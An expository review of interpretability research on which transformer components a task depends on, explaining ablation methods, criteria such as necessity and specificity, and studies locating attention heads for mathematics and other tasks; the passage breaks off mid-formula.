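# Which components of a large language model a task depends on: evidence from ablation, pruning and localisation

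## Parts of a transformer and what it means for a task to depend on them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Almost all such models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each containing many smaller parts. To find out which parts a model needs for a given task, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject, some researchers switch parts off and see whether the model does worse. Others record which parts respond to the task, or estimate each part's contribution from gradients. Others use pruning, which deletes parts permanently, usually to make the model smaller.

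A component is any part of a transformer that researchers can remove or alter on its own. Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the input (zero is the simplest choice) and measuring how performance changes. Ablation studies have found that performance on some tasks collapses when researchers remove a handful of components or a tiny share of them, yet removing any single component usually has hardly any effect. Whether these findings conflict depends on what the components are and what it means for a task to depend on them.

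### One token's path through the model

A model should continue the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. This is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another.

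Each layer has several attention heads, followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a weight for each token up to the current one, mixes information from those tokens' streams in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In the example, one or more heads must bring the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. An MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to that vector, and multiplies the result by another matrix, the down-projection, which brings it back to the length of the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at "cabinet" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the model gets the agreement right,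 "are" has a higher logit than "is".

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole process as a running sum:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is a token's residual stream after layer i, aᵢ is the output of that layer's attention heads and mᵢ is the output of its MLP block. Elhage and colleagues show that the attention output is a sum with one term per head, so setting a head to zero removes one term. Every later component takes its input from the same stream, so removing that term changes what all of them compute. An ablation therefore measures the head's own contribution together with the resulting changes in later components.

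### Neurons and hidden units

A neuron is one entry of the long vector inside an MLP block, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. A hidden unit, by contrast, is one coordinate of the residual stream at a given layer. The counts below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, and follow from the dimensions in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Component | Per layer | In all 32 layers |
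|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 32 | 1,024 |
| MLP blocks | 1 | 32 |
| Neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Hidden units | 4,096 | 131,072 |

Smaller models have similar proportions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) mainly uses models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, which have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

Papers use "unit" and "neuron" loosely. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) use "units" to mean hidden units in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) study MLP neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B as having "4096 neurons per layer", which is its number of hidden units. These differences affect how to interpret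 the main percentages in the papers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues select the top 1% of hidden units, which would be about 1,300 in Llama-3.1-8B, while Han and colleagues select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, which would be about 460 in the same model.

Neurons and hidden units also behave differently under ablation. A neuron always adds to the residual stream in the same direction, given by its column of the down-projection, and setting it to zero removes only that contribution. A hidden unit holds the sum of what the embedding and all earlier components have added at one coordinate. Setting it to zero removes part of each of their contributions, and later layers may then add to the coordinate again.

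Another reason to distinguish neurons from residual stream coordinates is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, while nothing in the architecture makes a single coordinate meaningful. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, adjusting every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues found a practical effect of this difference when they looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit is a small subset of components, with their connections, proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs. However, the rotation argument only concerns what the architecture guarantees, and training may still give individual coordinates a role. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found hidden units whose removal hurt grammatical judgements.

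### What counts as a task

In these studies a "task" is a dataset, a prompt format and a metric, so two studies of subject–verb agreement can use different tasks. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take theirs from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. They measure accuracy, which is how often the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Arora and colleagues give the model an unfinished sentence such as "The parents" and measure the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Other studies use the loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the text that actually came next. The prompt format also varies. Han and colleagues put a task-specific template in front of many of their 46 tasks, so the model has to handle the template as well as the problem.

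Whether an ablation seems to matter can depend on the metric. Suppose that removing a head shrinks the logit difference between "are" and "is" from 4 to 1 on every sentence in a dataset where "are" is correct. The model still gives "are" the higher logit each time, so accuracy does not change, even though the logit difference has fallen by three quarters. On harder sentences, where the difference started at 2, the same drop of 3 would make every answer wrong.

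The components a study identifies can depend on its method and on the wording of its test sentences. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which a model must finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which different combinations of metric and input alteration picked out different subsets of the attention heads already known to take part, and no combination found them all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits for this task in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on several sentence patterns. Its score, faithfulness, is 1 when the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. One circuit, found on sentences with added filler, scored 0.33 on plain two-person sentences and −0.18 on three-person ones.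 Both scores are poor, so the result is better evidence that such circuits are unstable than of which heads GPT-2 uses.

However, some results hold across datasets. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time and compared the effects on two test sets for the same task, one of them from a different domain. The effects correlated at above 0.5, so heads that mattered on one set tended to matter on the other, but with many exceptions. ASClaim such as "the model needs this head for agreement" therefore applies to one dataset, one format and one metric, and further tests are needed to show how far it extends.

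### Four criteria and a control

"Depends on" has several meanings, even for a single task. Li and Subramani distinguish four of them, and an invented example shows how they differ. A model has 300,000 neurons, and some method has selected 300 of them as important for two-digit addition. An experimenter sets these 300 to zero, measures accuracy on addition and on two unrelated tasks, then restores them and repeats the test with 300 neurons chosen at random.

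| Task | Intact model | Selected 300 removed | Random 300 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 90% | 30% | 87% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 95% | 36% | 93% |
| Naming capital cities | 80% | 23% | 78% |

A set of components is necessary for a task if ablating it lowers performance more than ablating a matched random control, which is the same number of components of the same type chosen at random. Li and Subramani choose the control from outside the selected set. They define necessity as the accuracy with the control ablated minus the accuracy with the selected set ablated, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For addition, the intact model's accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 87% with the control ablated and to 30% with the selected neurons ablated, so necessity is (87 − 30) / 90, or about 0.63.

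The control is needed because removing any part of a model can lower its performance. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed a random 1% of hidden units, accuracy fell by 1.68% on average across seven models, so a drop of about that size after removing selected units is no evidence that the task depends on those units in particular. Matching by type matters because an MLP block does far more than a single attention head. If the selected set were mostly MLP blocks and the control mostly heads, almost any selection would look necessary. Some studies add another comparison. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), for example, also removes the units that were least active during the task.

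The invented set fails on specificity. A set is specific if removing it harms its own task more than it harms other tasks. Removing the 300 neurons lowers performance by 60 points on addition, but also by 59 on agreement and 57 on capital cities. Li and Subramani define the specificity gap as the loss on the set's own task minus the average loss on the other tasks, which here is 60 − 58, or 2 points. These neurons are therefore not "addition neurons" in any useful sense. They may keep the residual stream at a normal scale, or do something else that every prediction requires. If agreement had fallen only to 92% and capital cities to 77%, the gap would have been 57 points, with the same necessity score. Li and Subramani found a similar pattern in circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. With one of their two scoring methods, the average gap was 0.7 points, even though most of those circuits passed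 the necessity test.

How informative the gap is depends on which tasks are compared. A set of components identified for addition might look specific when the other tasks are grammar and geography, but not when subtraction is included. In a stricter design, researchers also remove the other tasks' components and test whether the model can still add.

To test whether a set of components is sufficient, the experimenter ablates everything outside it and measures how much performance remains. Faithfulness, in the version Arora and colleagues use, is the score of the set alone minus the score with everything ablated, divided by the intact model's score minus that same baseline. If the 300 neurons alone scored 18% on addition, the intact model 90% and the fully ablated model 0%, faithfulness would be 18 / 90, or 0.2. The set would then be far from sufficient, even though it is necessary.

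A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two heads both carry the plural of "keys" to the verb's position, and either alone is enough. Neither is necessary for that step, since removing one leaves the other. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that a high faithfulness score shows how much performance a circuit can support, but that components outside the circuit may compensate when it is removed. It therefore reports a separate measure of necessity, which equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidate components together. Unlike Li and Subramani's measure, this one has no random control, so the two sets of necessity scores are not comparable.

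Finally, consistency is the extent to which the same components turn up across different examples of one task. Li and Subramani score every component on each of 1,000 examples and keep the top few percent for each. The components that recur in, say, at least half the examples form the task set. They then measure what share of each example's own list is in that set. If the list for 47 + 18 has 300 neurons and 210 of them are in the task set, the share for that problem is 70%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues use a test that is easier to pass. They split the sentence pairs for one phenomenon into halves, select units on each half and compare the selections. Averaging over 500 pairs smooths out differences between individual sentences, so a set can pass this test and still overlap poorly with the lists for individual examples.

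### From brain lesions to attention heads

The reasoning behind ablation is much older than neural networks. In the 19th century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke linked particular losses of language to damage in particular parts of the brain. In the 20th, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobe. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, recount how lesions became the standard evidence that a region was necessary, while brain imaging was supposed to show which regions were sufficient. Neuroscientists lost hope of combining the two as they accepted that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour. Early neural network researchers borrowed the method, at first disabling units at random. According to Millière and Buckner (2024),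 in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, they found that performance tended to decline gradually, a property known as graceful degradation. Researchers later began to target particular units.

A well-known study of a microchip shows why a component that a task depends on may not be specialised for that task. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the processor of an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games they tried. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, and a naive reader might conclude that those transistors were specific to that game. They would pass the tests of necessity and specificity with those three games as the tasks. But each one actually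 helps carry out some simple operation, such as addition, in a way that only that game happened to need.

This research on transformers began with two papers from 2019, both largely about machine translation. Michel and colleagues took a translation model with 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence, and removed them one at a time. Only 8 removals changed the translation score significantly, and half of those raised it. They concluded that most heads were "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because heads that were redundant individually could not all be removed together. They could prune about 20% of all the heads in the translation model, and 40% in BERT, a language model from Google, before performance dropped sharply.

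Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let the model adapt as it lost heads. They attached a gate to each encoder head, added a penalty for every open gate and continued training. The model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard translation score out of 100. Heads with a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject, were the last to be removed. In the translation model of Michel and colleagues, which was not retrained, cutting the encoder's self-attention heads to a similar fraction lowered BLEU from 36 to around 30. The models, languages and selection methods differed, so retraining may not explain the whole difference. But a model that translates well with 10 heads after further training may have used many more before it.

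## Switching off attention heads, and what replaces the missing output

Michel and colleagues removed a head by setting its output to zero. Any replacement value, including zero, can itself disrupt the model if later layers would not normally receive it. The task then appears to depend on the head more than it does.

### Four replacements

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write A(x) for a component's output on input x, and M_A(x, a) for the model's prediction when an experimenter sets that output to a. M(x) is the intact model's prediction. They measure the damage from an ablation as

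Δ = E[ L(M_A(x, a), M(x)) ]

where E is the average over a dataset and L is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. Δ is zero if the ablation changes nothing. The methods below differ only in the value of a.

| Ablation | Replacement a | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the model do when the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E[A(x)], the average output over a dataset | How does it do when the output no longer varies with the input? |
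| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), the output on an altered input π(x) | How does it do when the component carries information from the altered input? |
| Optimal | a*, the fixed value with the smallest Δ | How well can the model do with any fixed output in the component's place? |

Suppose a head carries the information that "keys" is plural to the end of "The keys to the cabinet". Zero ablation removes everything the head adds. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset, so the effect depends on the dataset. If half the sentences have singular subjects, the average output carries little information about number, and the model loses the information it needs. If every subject is plural, the average output still signals a plural, and the model may still choose "are". *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a head's output as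 its mean plus a deviation for the particular input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head with a large but nearly constant output can therefore seem essential under zero ablation but unimportant under mean ablation.

In counterfactual ablation, the experimenter runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", records the head's output and inserts it into the run on "The keys to the cabinet". Since the two inputs differ only in the subject's grammatical number, the result shows whether the head carries information about it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of locating model behaviour, gives the usual argument for this method, that the inserted value is one the model really produces. It also stresses that the altered input largely defines the task. In indirect object identification, replacing a name with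 a random one tests whether the model prefers the correct name to a random name, not whether it produces the correct name at all.

Good altered inputs can be hard to find because the two inputs should match token for token. Li and Janson give pairs that cannot, such as "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". Adding "not" shifts every later token by one position, so the experimenter would insert the output for "a" at the position of "city". Counterfactual ablation also removes less than the other methods, because the altered input shares most of its words with the original and the inserted value can still give the model useful information about the original.

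### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either because the new value suits some other input or because it conflicts with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the classifier can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If an experimenter instead inserts the component's output for x′ while the model processes x, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the component's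 information helped the model.

Optimal ablation is meant to measure deletion alone, by replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the smallest Δ. This constant has no closed-form expression, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a smaller Δ. A random replacement, such as the component's output on another input, gives the average Δ of many constants, which cannot be lower than the minimum. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than zero, the mean or a random replacement does, so any extra damage from those three must be spoofing.

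The extra damage was large. Li and Janson applied each method one at a time to the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. One of the methods was resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input chosen at random.

| Replacement | Average Δ | Optimal Δ as a share of this Δ, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
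|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement. The rank correlation between zero and counterfactual ablation was 0.590, so the two methods often ranked a pair of components in opposite orders. Optimal and counterfactual ablation gave similar results for the median component, but the average Δ was about eight times larger under counterfactual ablation, so the results must have differed greatly for a few components.

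A small Δ can still be misleading, because the optimal constant can reflect the dataset as a whole, even though it carries no information about an individual input. If the answer in a dataset is always "are", the constant could push the model towards "are". Li and Janson concede that when they ablate many components at once, the fitted constants may bring out mechanisms that the intact model does not use for the task. It is safer to treat the optimal Δ as the least damage that any fixed replacement can do. The method also takes a lot of computation, and Mueller and colleagues found that it became impractical as models grew. In their benchmark, circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored better than circuits found with mean or optimal ablation, which scored about the same as each other. They note that this was to be expected, because the scoring also used counterfactual ablation.

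Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), found that the choice of replacement can matter even when the ablated parts aren't selected for a task. They replaced a random half of the individual numbers that make up the heads' outputs in Mistral 7B. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% when they replaced each number with its most common value, 50% with its mean and 48% with zero, but to between 18% and 27% with values recorded on random or generated text. Zero did fairly well here because most of these numbers are centred near zero. It did badly in Li and Janson's experiment, which replaced whole components and used a much narrower task, so the ranking of methods may not hold across settings.

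Experimenters who remove a head by setting its output to zero can easily zero the wrong values. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, the output projection, to get the vector it adds to the residual stream. Removing one head requires zeroing its slice before the multiplication. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a slice of the same length after the multiplication, when every coordinate already mixes contributions from all the heads. Huang compared the two versions on GPT-2 small with a task that requires copying a repeated word. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

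### Removing heads in random groups

After choosing a replacement, the experimenter has to find the heads that matter. The direct method is to remove each head in turn, leave out the one whose removal hurts performance most, and repeat. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding five this way takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, needed 100 to 400. They zeroed random groups of heads and estimated each head's effect from the results using compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero.

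For example, a hypothetical model with four attention heads has an accuracy of 80% when intact, and xⱼ is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing head j.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 50% | x₁ + x₃ = −30 |
| 1 and 4 | 50% | x₁ + x₄ = −30 |
| 2 and 3 | 80% | x₂ + x₃ = 0 |

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. Head 1 may be responsible for the whole 30-point drop, with the other heads having no effect. Or removing heads 1, 3 and 4 could each lower the score by 15 points, while removing head 2 raises it by 15. Both solutions fit the measurements exactly. The method selects the sparsest solution, the one with the fewest heads that have any effect, and so assigns the whole drop to head 1.

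This method assumes that only a few heads matter much for the task (sparsity) and that removing several heads lowers performance by roughly the sum of the drops from removing each one alone (additivity). If additivity fails, the answer can be wrong. Suppose the invented model does badly only when it loses head 1 together with head 3 or head 4. The three measurements would be the same and the method would still pick head 1, although removing head 1 by itself would not lower performance.

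For a real model the calculation is a Lasso regression, which finds the x that minimises

(1/2n) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ‖x‖₁

n is the number of evaluations, y lists the accuracy in each, and β₀ is the baseline. Φ has one row per evaluation and one column per head, with a 1 where the evaluation removed that head and a 0 elsewhere. The first term is large when the estimated effects fit the measurements badly. The second is λ times the sum of the effects' absolute values, which drives most of them to zero.

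Bair and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, to look for the attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for mathematics. They ran 100 evaluations on the same 100 problems, each with about 20 heads switched off, and balanced the groups so that every head was switched off about twice. Two measurements, each with about 19 other heads also off, are enough to reveal a head whose removal lowers the score by 30 points, but hardly enough to reveal one whose removal lowers it by 2.

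### What the five heads cost

Bair and colleagues removed the five selected heads together and tested the model on the full datasets. Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 40.6 points on GSM8K over repeated searches, and about 1 point on four general benchmarks of language understanding and knowledge. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points. The intact model scores 78.5% on GSM8K, so necessity by Li and Subramani's formula is about 0.44.

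Using zeros as the replacement explains little of this result. When Bair and colleagues replaced the same heads' outputs with their means, the GSM8K score still fell by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 for zeros. Spoofing could account for most of the effect of Li and Janson's typical component because that effect was small, whereas removing the mathematics heads has a very large effect. Nobody has tested these heads with counterfactual or optimal ablation, which might lower the figure further.

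Two heads account for most of the loss. Removing only head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15 lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both heads in a study of arithmetic, where one tended to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This overlap is good evidence that the search found something real, because the earlier study used a different method and proposed a role for each head. Removing the five heads chosen on GSM8K also lowered the score on Arithmetic, a dataset of bare sums, by 60.2 points.

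The smaller effects are less clear. Bair and colleagues compared their lists with the ranking from removing each head alone. With 100 evaluations, their top two contained on average half of that ranking's top two, and their top five contained a third of its top five. With 300 evaluations, these figures rose to about 67% and 53%. They explain the low overlap by arguing that only two heads matter much and the remaining places go to heads with weak effects. This is plausible, but it makes the other three heads on a list of five "mathematics heads" unreliable. Those weaker effects are not always negligible, since in one run the fifth head added another 8.8 points to the loss.

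A search that allows for interactions between heads gave much the same result. Bair and colleagues ran ProxySPEX, an existing method that estimates these interactions, on the 96 heads of layers 14 to 16. With 500 evaluations, it found five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points. Their own method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and found five whose removal lowered it by 41.1. Assuming that the heads' effects add up therefore seems good enough for finding the strongest mathematics heads, although ProxySPEX had far fewer evaluations here than its developers used.

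The five heads are necessary but not sufficient for the model's usual performance. In preliminary tests, Bair and colleagues kept the task's heads, removed most of the others and got poor results. This is expected, since a model also has to read the problem, keep track of word order and produce text. But it rules out the interpretation that a small module inside the model does mathematics on its own.

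The same procedure gave large losses in all six models.

| Model | Intact GSM8K score | Points lost | Share of intact score lost | Points lost on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8% | 23.3 | 51% | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6% | 60.5 | 73% | 1.0 |
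| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5% | 31.7 | 50% | 0.7 |

The mathematics results give little support for Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise their skills more strongly. The smallest Llama model loses the fewest points in its family but the largest share of its original score. Among the Qwen models, the largest loses the fewest points.

They also searched for heads needed for writing code, swearing and rhyming. Removing five coding heads lowered scores on a programming benchmark by 7 to 12 points for the Llama models and by 35 to 49 points for the Qwen models. Removing one head from Llama-3.1-8B cut the number of swear words in its replies to 12 prompts by about 80%. The test only counts swear words, so the drop could mean either that the model lost the vocabulary or that it became more inclined to refuse.

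### Heads that many tasks need

The search also found heads that were not specific to any one task, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. They found these in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. The table gives the change in score when they removed one such head from Llama-3.1-8B. HumanEval is a programming test, HellaSwag requires the model to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. L1H29 means head 29 of layer 1, counting both from zero.

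| Head removed | GSM8K | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact score) | 78.5 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

Without L1H29, the model often repeated one sentence of its working on GSM8K, and on another programming benchmark it answered every question with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. "Universal" is too strong, since none of the three heads had much effect on rhyming and L1H31 had almost none on MMLU.

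L1H29 would top a list of mathematics heads based only on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues filtered out the universal heads before reporting their main results. That is reasonable if the aim is to find specialised heads, but it means that the 1-point loss on general benchmarks is partly a result of this selection. Huang's experiment shows what can happen without such a filter. Four of the five heads that mattered most for copying in GPT-2 small were in the first two layers. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word in copying by 0.41 on average, against 0.03 for heads chosen at random. Removing one also lowered the log-probability by about 0.27 on arithmetic. The difference between the two tasks was not reliably larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank when Huang repeated the test with more examples (p = 0.274).

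The damage from ablating L0H31 may depend on replacing its output with zero. This head attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. Because nothing comes before the marker, its residual stream is the same for every input, so the head adds nearly the same vector each time. Zero ablation removes that vector, while mean ablation would leave it almost unchanged. Bair and colleagues compared the two methods only on the mathematics heads, so it is not known whether the model needs information from L0H31 or only a constant that later layers rely on.

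Li and Subramani also found shared components. Their circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B had 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads in common. One of these heads, in layer 4, was also an attention sink, but it is not one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues list for the same model. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's, performance on other tasks usually fell about as much as performance on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the unshared components took away 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic may be more localised than most tasks, in which case the mathematics heads are a poor guide to other tasks.

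Another group of heads seems tied to the format of a question. Bair and colleagues searched for heads behind WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B they found none with a large effect, and removing the top five lowered scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the performance on all three subjects. Removing head 14 of layer 0 from Llama-3.2-3B lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, about the level of guessing among four options. But it also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 60.4% to 23.7%, while the score on GSM8K, which asks for worked answers to maths problems, fell by only 1.3 points. A researcher who had tested only WMDP might have concluded that the head was specific to hazardous knowledge.

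Bair and colleagues suggest that the smaller models depend on these heads for multiple-choice knowledge questions, but even that may be too broad, because the score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, did not fall. Evaluation software commonly has the model pick a letter on MMLU and WMDP but compares the full text of the answers on ARC, so the heads may only connect an answer with its letter.

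### Learning a gate for each head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called its gate, rather than just keeping or removing the head as in the studies so far. They learn all the gates at once. Voita and colleagues also used gates, but let the rest of the model adapt. Nam and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed, so setting a gate to 0 is the same as zero ablation.

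They choose the gates G to minimise

−Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(Gₕ)

The first sum is the log-probability of the correct text y given the prompt x, so minimising its negative improves performance on the task. In the second sum, σ⁻¹ is an increasing function that turns a gate into a score, with a cap to keep this sum from dominating. The second sum gently pushes every gate open when λ is positive and shut when λ is negative. Without this push, a head with no effect on the task could end up with any gate value. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates without the push, then fit them again from that starting point with the push in each direction.

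| Label | Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed shut |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 |

A facilitating head stays on despite the pressure to switch it off, because switching it off would hurt performance. An interfering head stays off because the model does better without it. To check the labels, Nam and colleagues switched individual heads on and off while leaving the other gates in place. The probability of the correct text changed in the expected direction for each label.

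They applied the method to four Llama models on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. About 53% of heads were facilitating for mathematics, against 26% for syntax and 27% for common sense. The mathematics figure is compatible with the finding that two heads account for most of the loss on GSM8K, because the studies measure different things. Bair and colleagues looked for heads whose removal greatly reduces the number of correct answers when nearly everything else is present. With the gating method, a gate can stay open, and its head can count as facilitating, even if the head makes the correct text only slightly more probable. The mathematics data also consist of long written solutions, so heads needed for English or mathematical notation count as well.

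The labels also changed between runs when Nam and colleagues repeated each fit ten times from different random starting points. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating for syntax in at least one run, but only 1.4% in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. They conclude that the model contains several different sets of heads that are each enough for the task, and that each fit finds one of them. If so, the label from a single run describes a head's role in one such set, and a head labelled irrelevant in one run may be facilitating in another. The higher consistency for mathematics fits the other evidence that some heads used for mathematics are hard to replace.

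Nam and colleagues compared these results with causal mediation analysis, in which researchers run the model on a corrupted prompt, restore one head's normal output and see whether the correct answer returns. The heads identified that way had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. However, they gave each head its highest score from 10 or 20 runs, so the comparison shows that these heads tend to take part in at least one sufficient set, but not whether the model always needs them.

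In a variant of the method, they fitted gates to preserve one ability and destroy another. They used six simple word tasks, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, and presented each either with ten worked examples, from which the model had to infer the task, or with an instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. Accuracy on plurals was originally 98% in both formats. With gates meant to preserve learning from examples, it fell to 92% in the format with ten examples and to 0% in the format with an instruction. With gates meant to preserve instruction following, it fell to 21% in the instruction format and to 0% in the other. Across the six tasks, the gates preserved learning from examples on four and instruction following on three. The model thus seems to use partly different heads to infer a task and to follow an instruction,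 but on some tasks, closing gates to destroy one ability also removes heads that the other needs.

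## Choosing units by how strongly they activate

Llama-3.1-8B has more than 100 times as many hidden units as attention heads, far too many to switch off one at a time. Recording activations takes much less compute, because a single run of the model on a text gives a value for every unit. Researchers compare activations on two kinds of text, only one of which involves the task, and rank the units by how much more strongly they activate on the task text. They then ablate the highest-ranked units.

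Earlier searches for task-related neurons also relied on activations. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified neurons whose activations predicted the correct label in a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and called them "skill neurons". More recent studies rank units by how much their activations differ between two conditions, a method from neuroscience.

### A localiser from brain imaging

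Neuroscientists call this kind of comparison a localiser. To find a person's language areas, they scan the brain while the person reads sentences and while the person reads lists of invented words. Both involve looking at letters, so visual areas respond about equally and the comparison excludes them. The areas that respond more to sentences make up what neuroscientists call the language network.

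AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on each text and record every hidden unit at the last token, after each layer.
2. Take absolute values, so that −3 counts as just as strong a response as 3.
3. For each unit, compare the 240 values for sentences with the 240 values for non-words, using Welch's t-test.
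4. Rank the units by t and select the top share, usually 1%.
5. Set the selected units to zero, measure performance, and repeat with the same number of random units.

The statistic in step 3 is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

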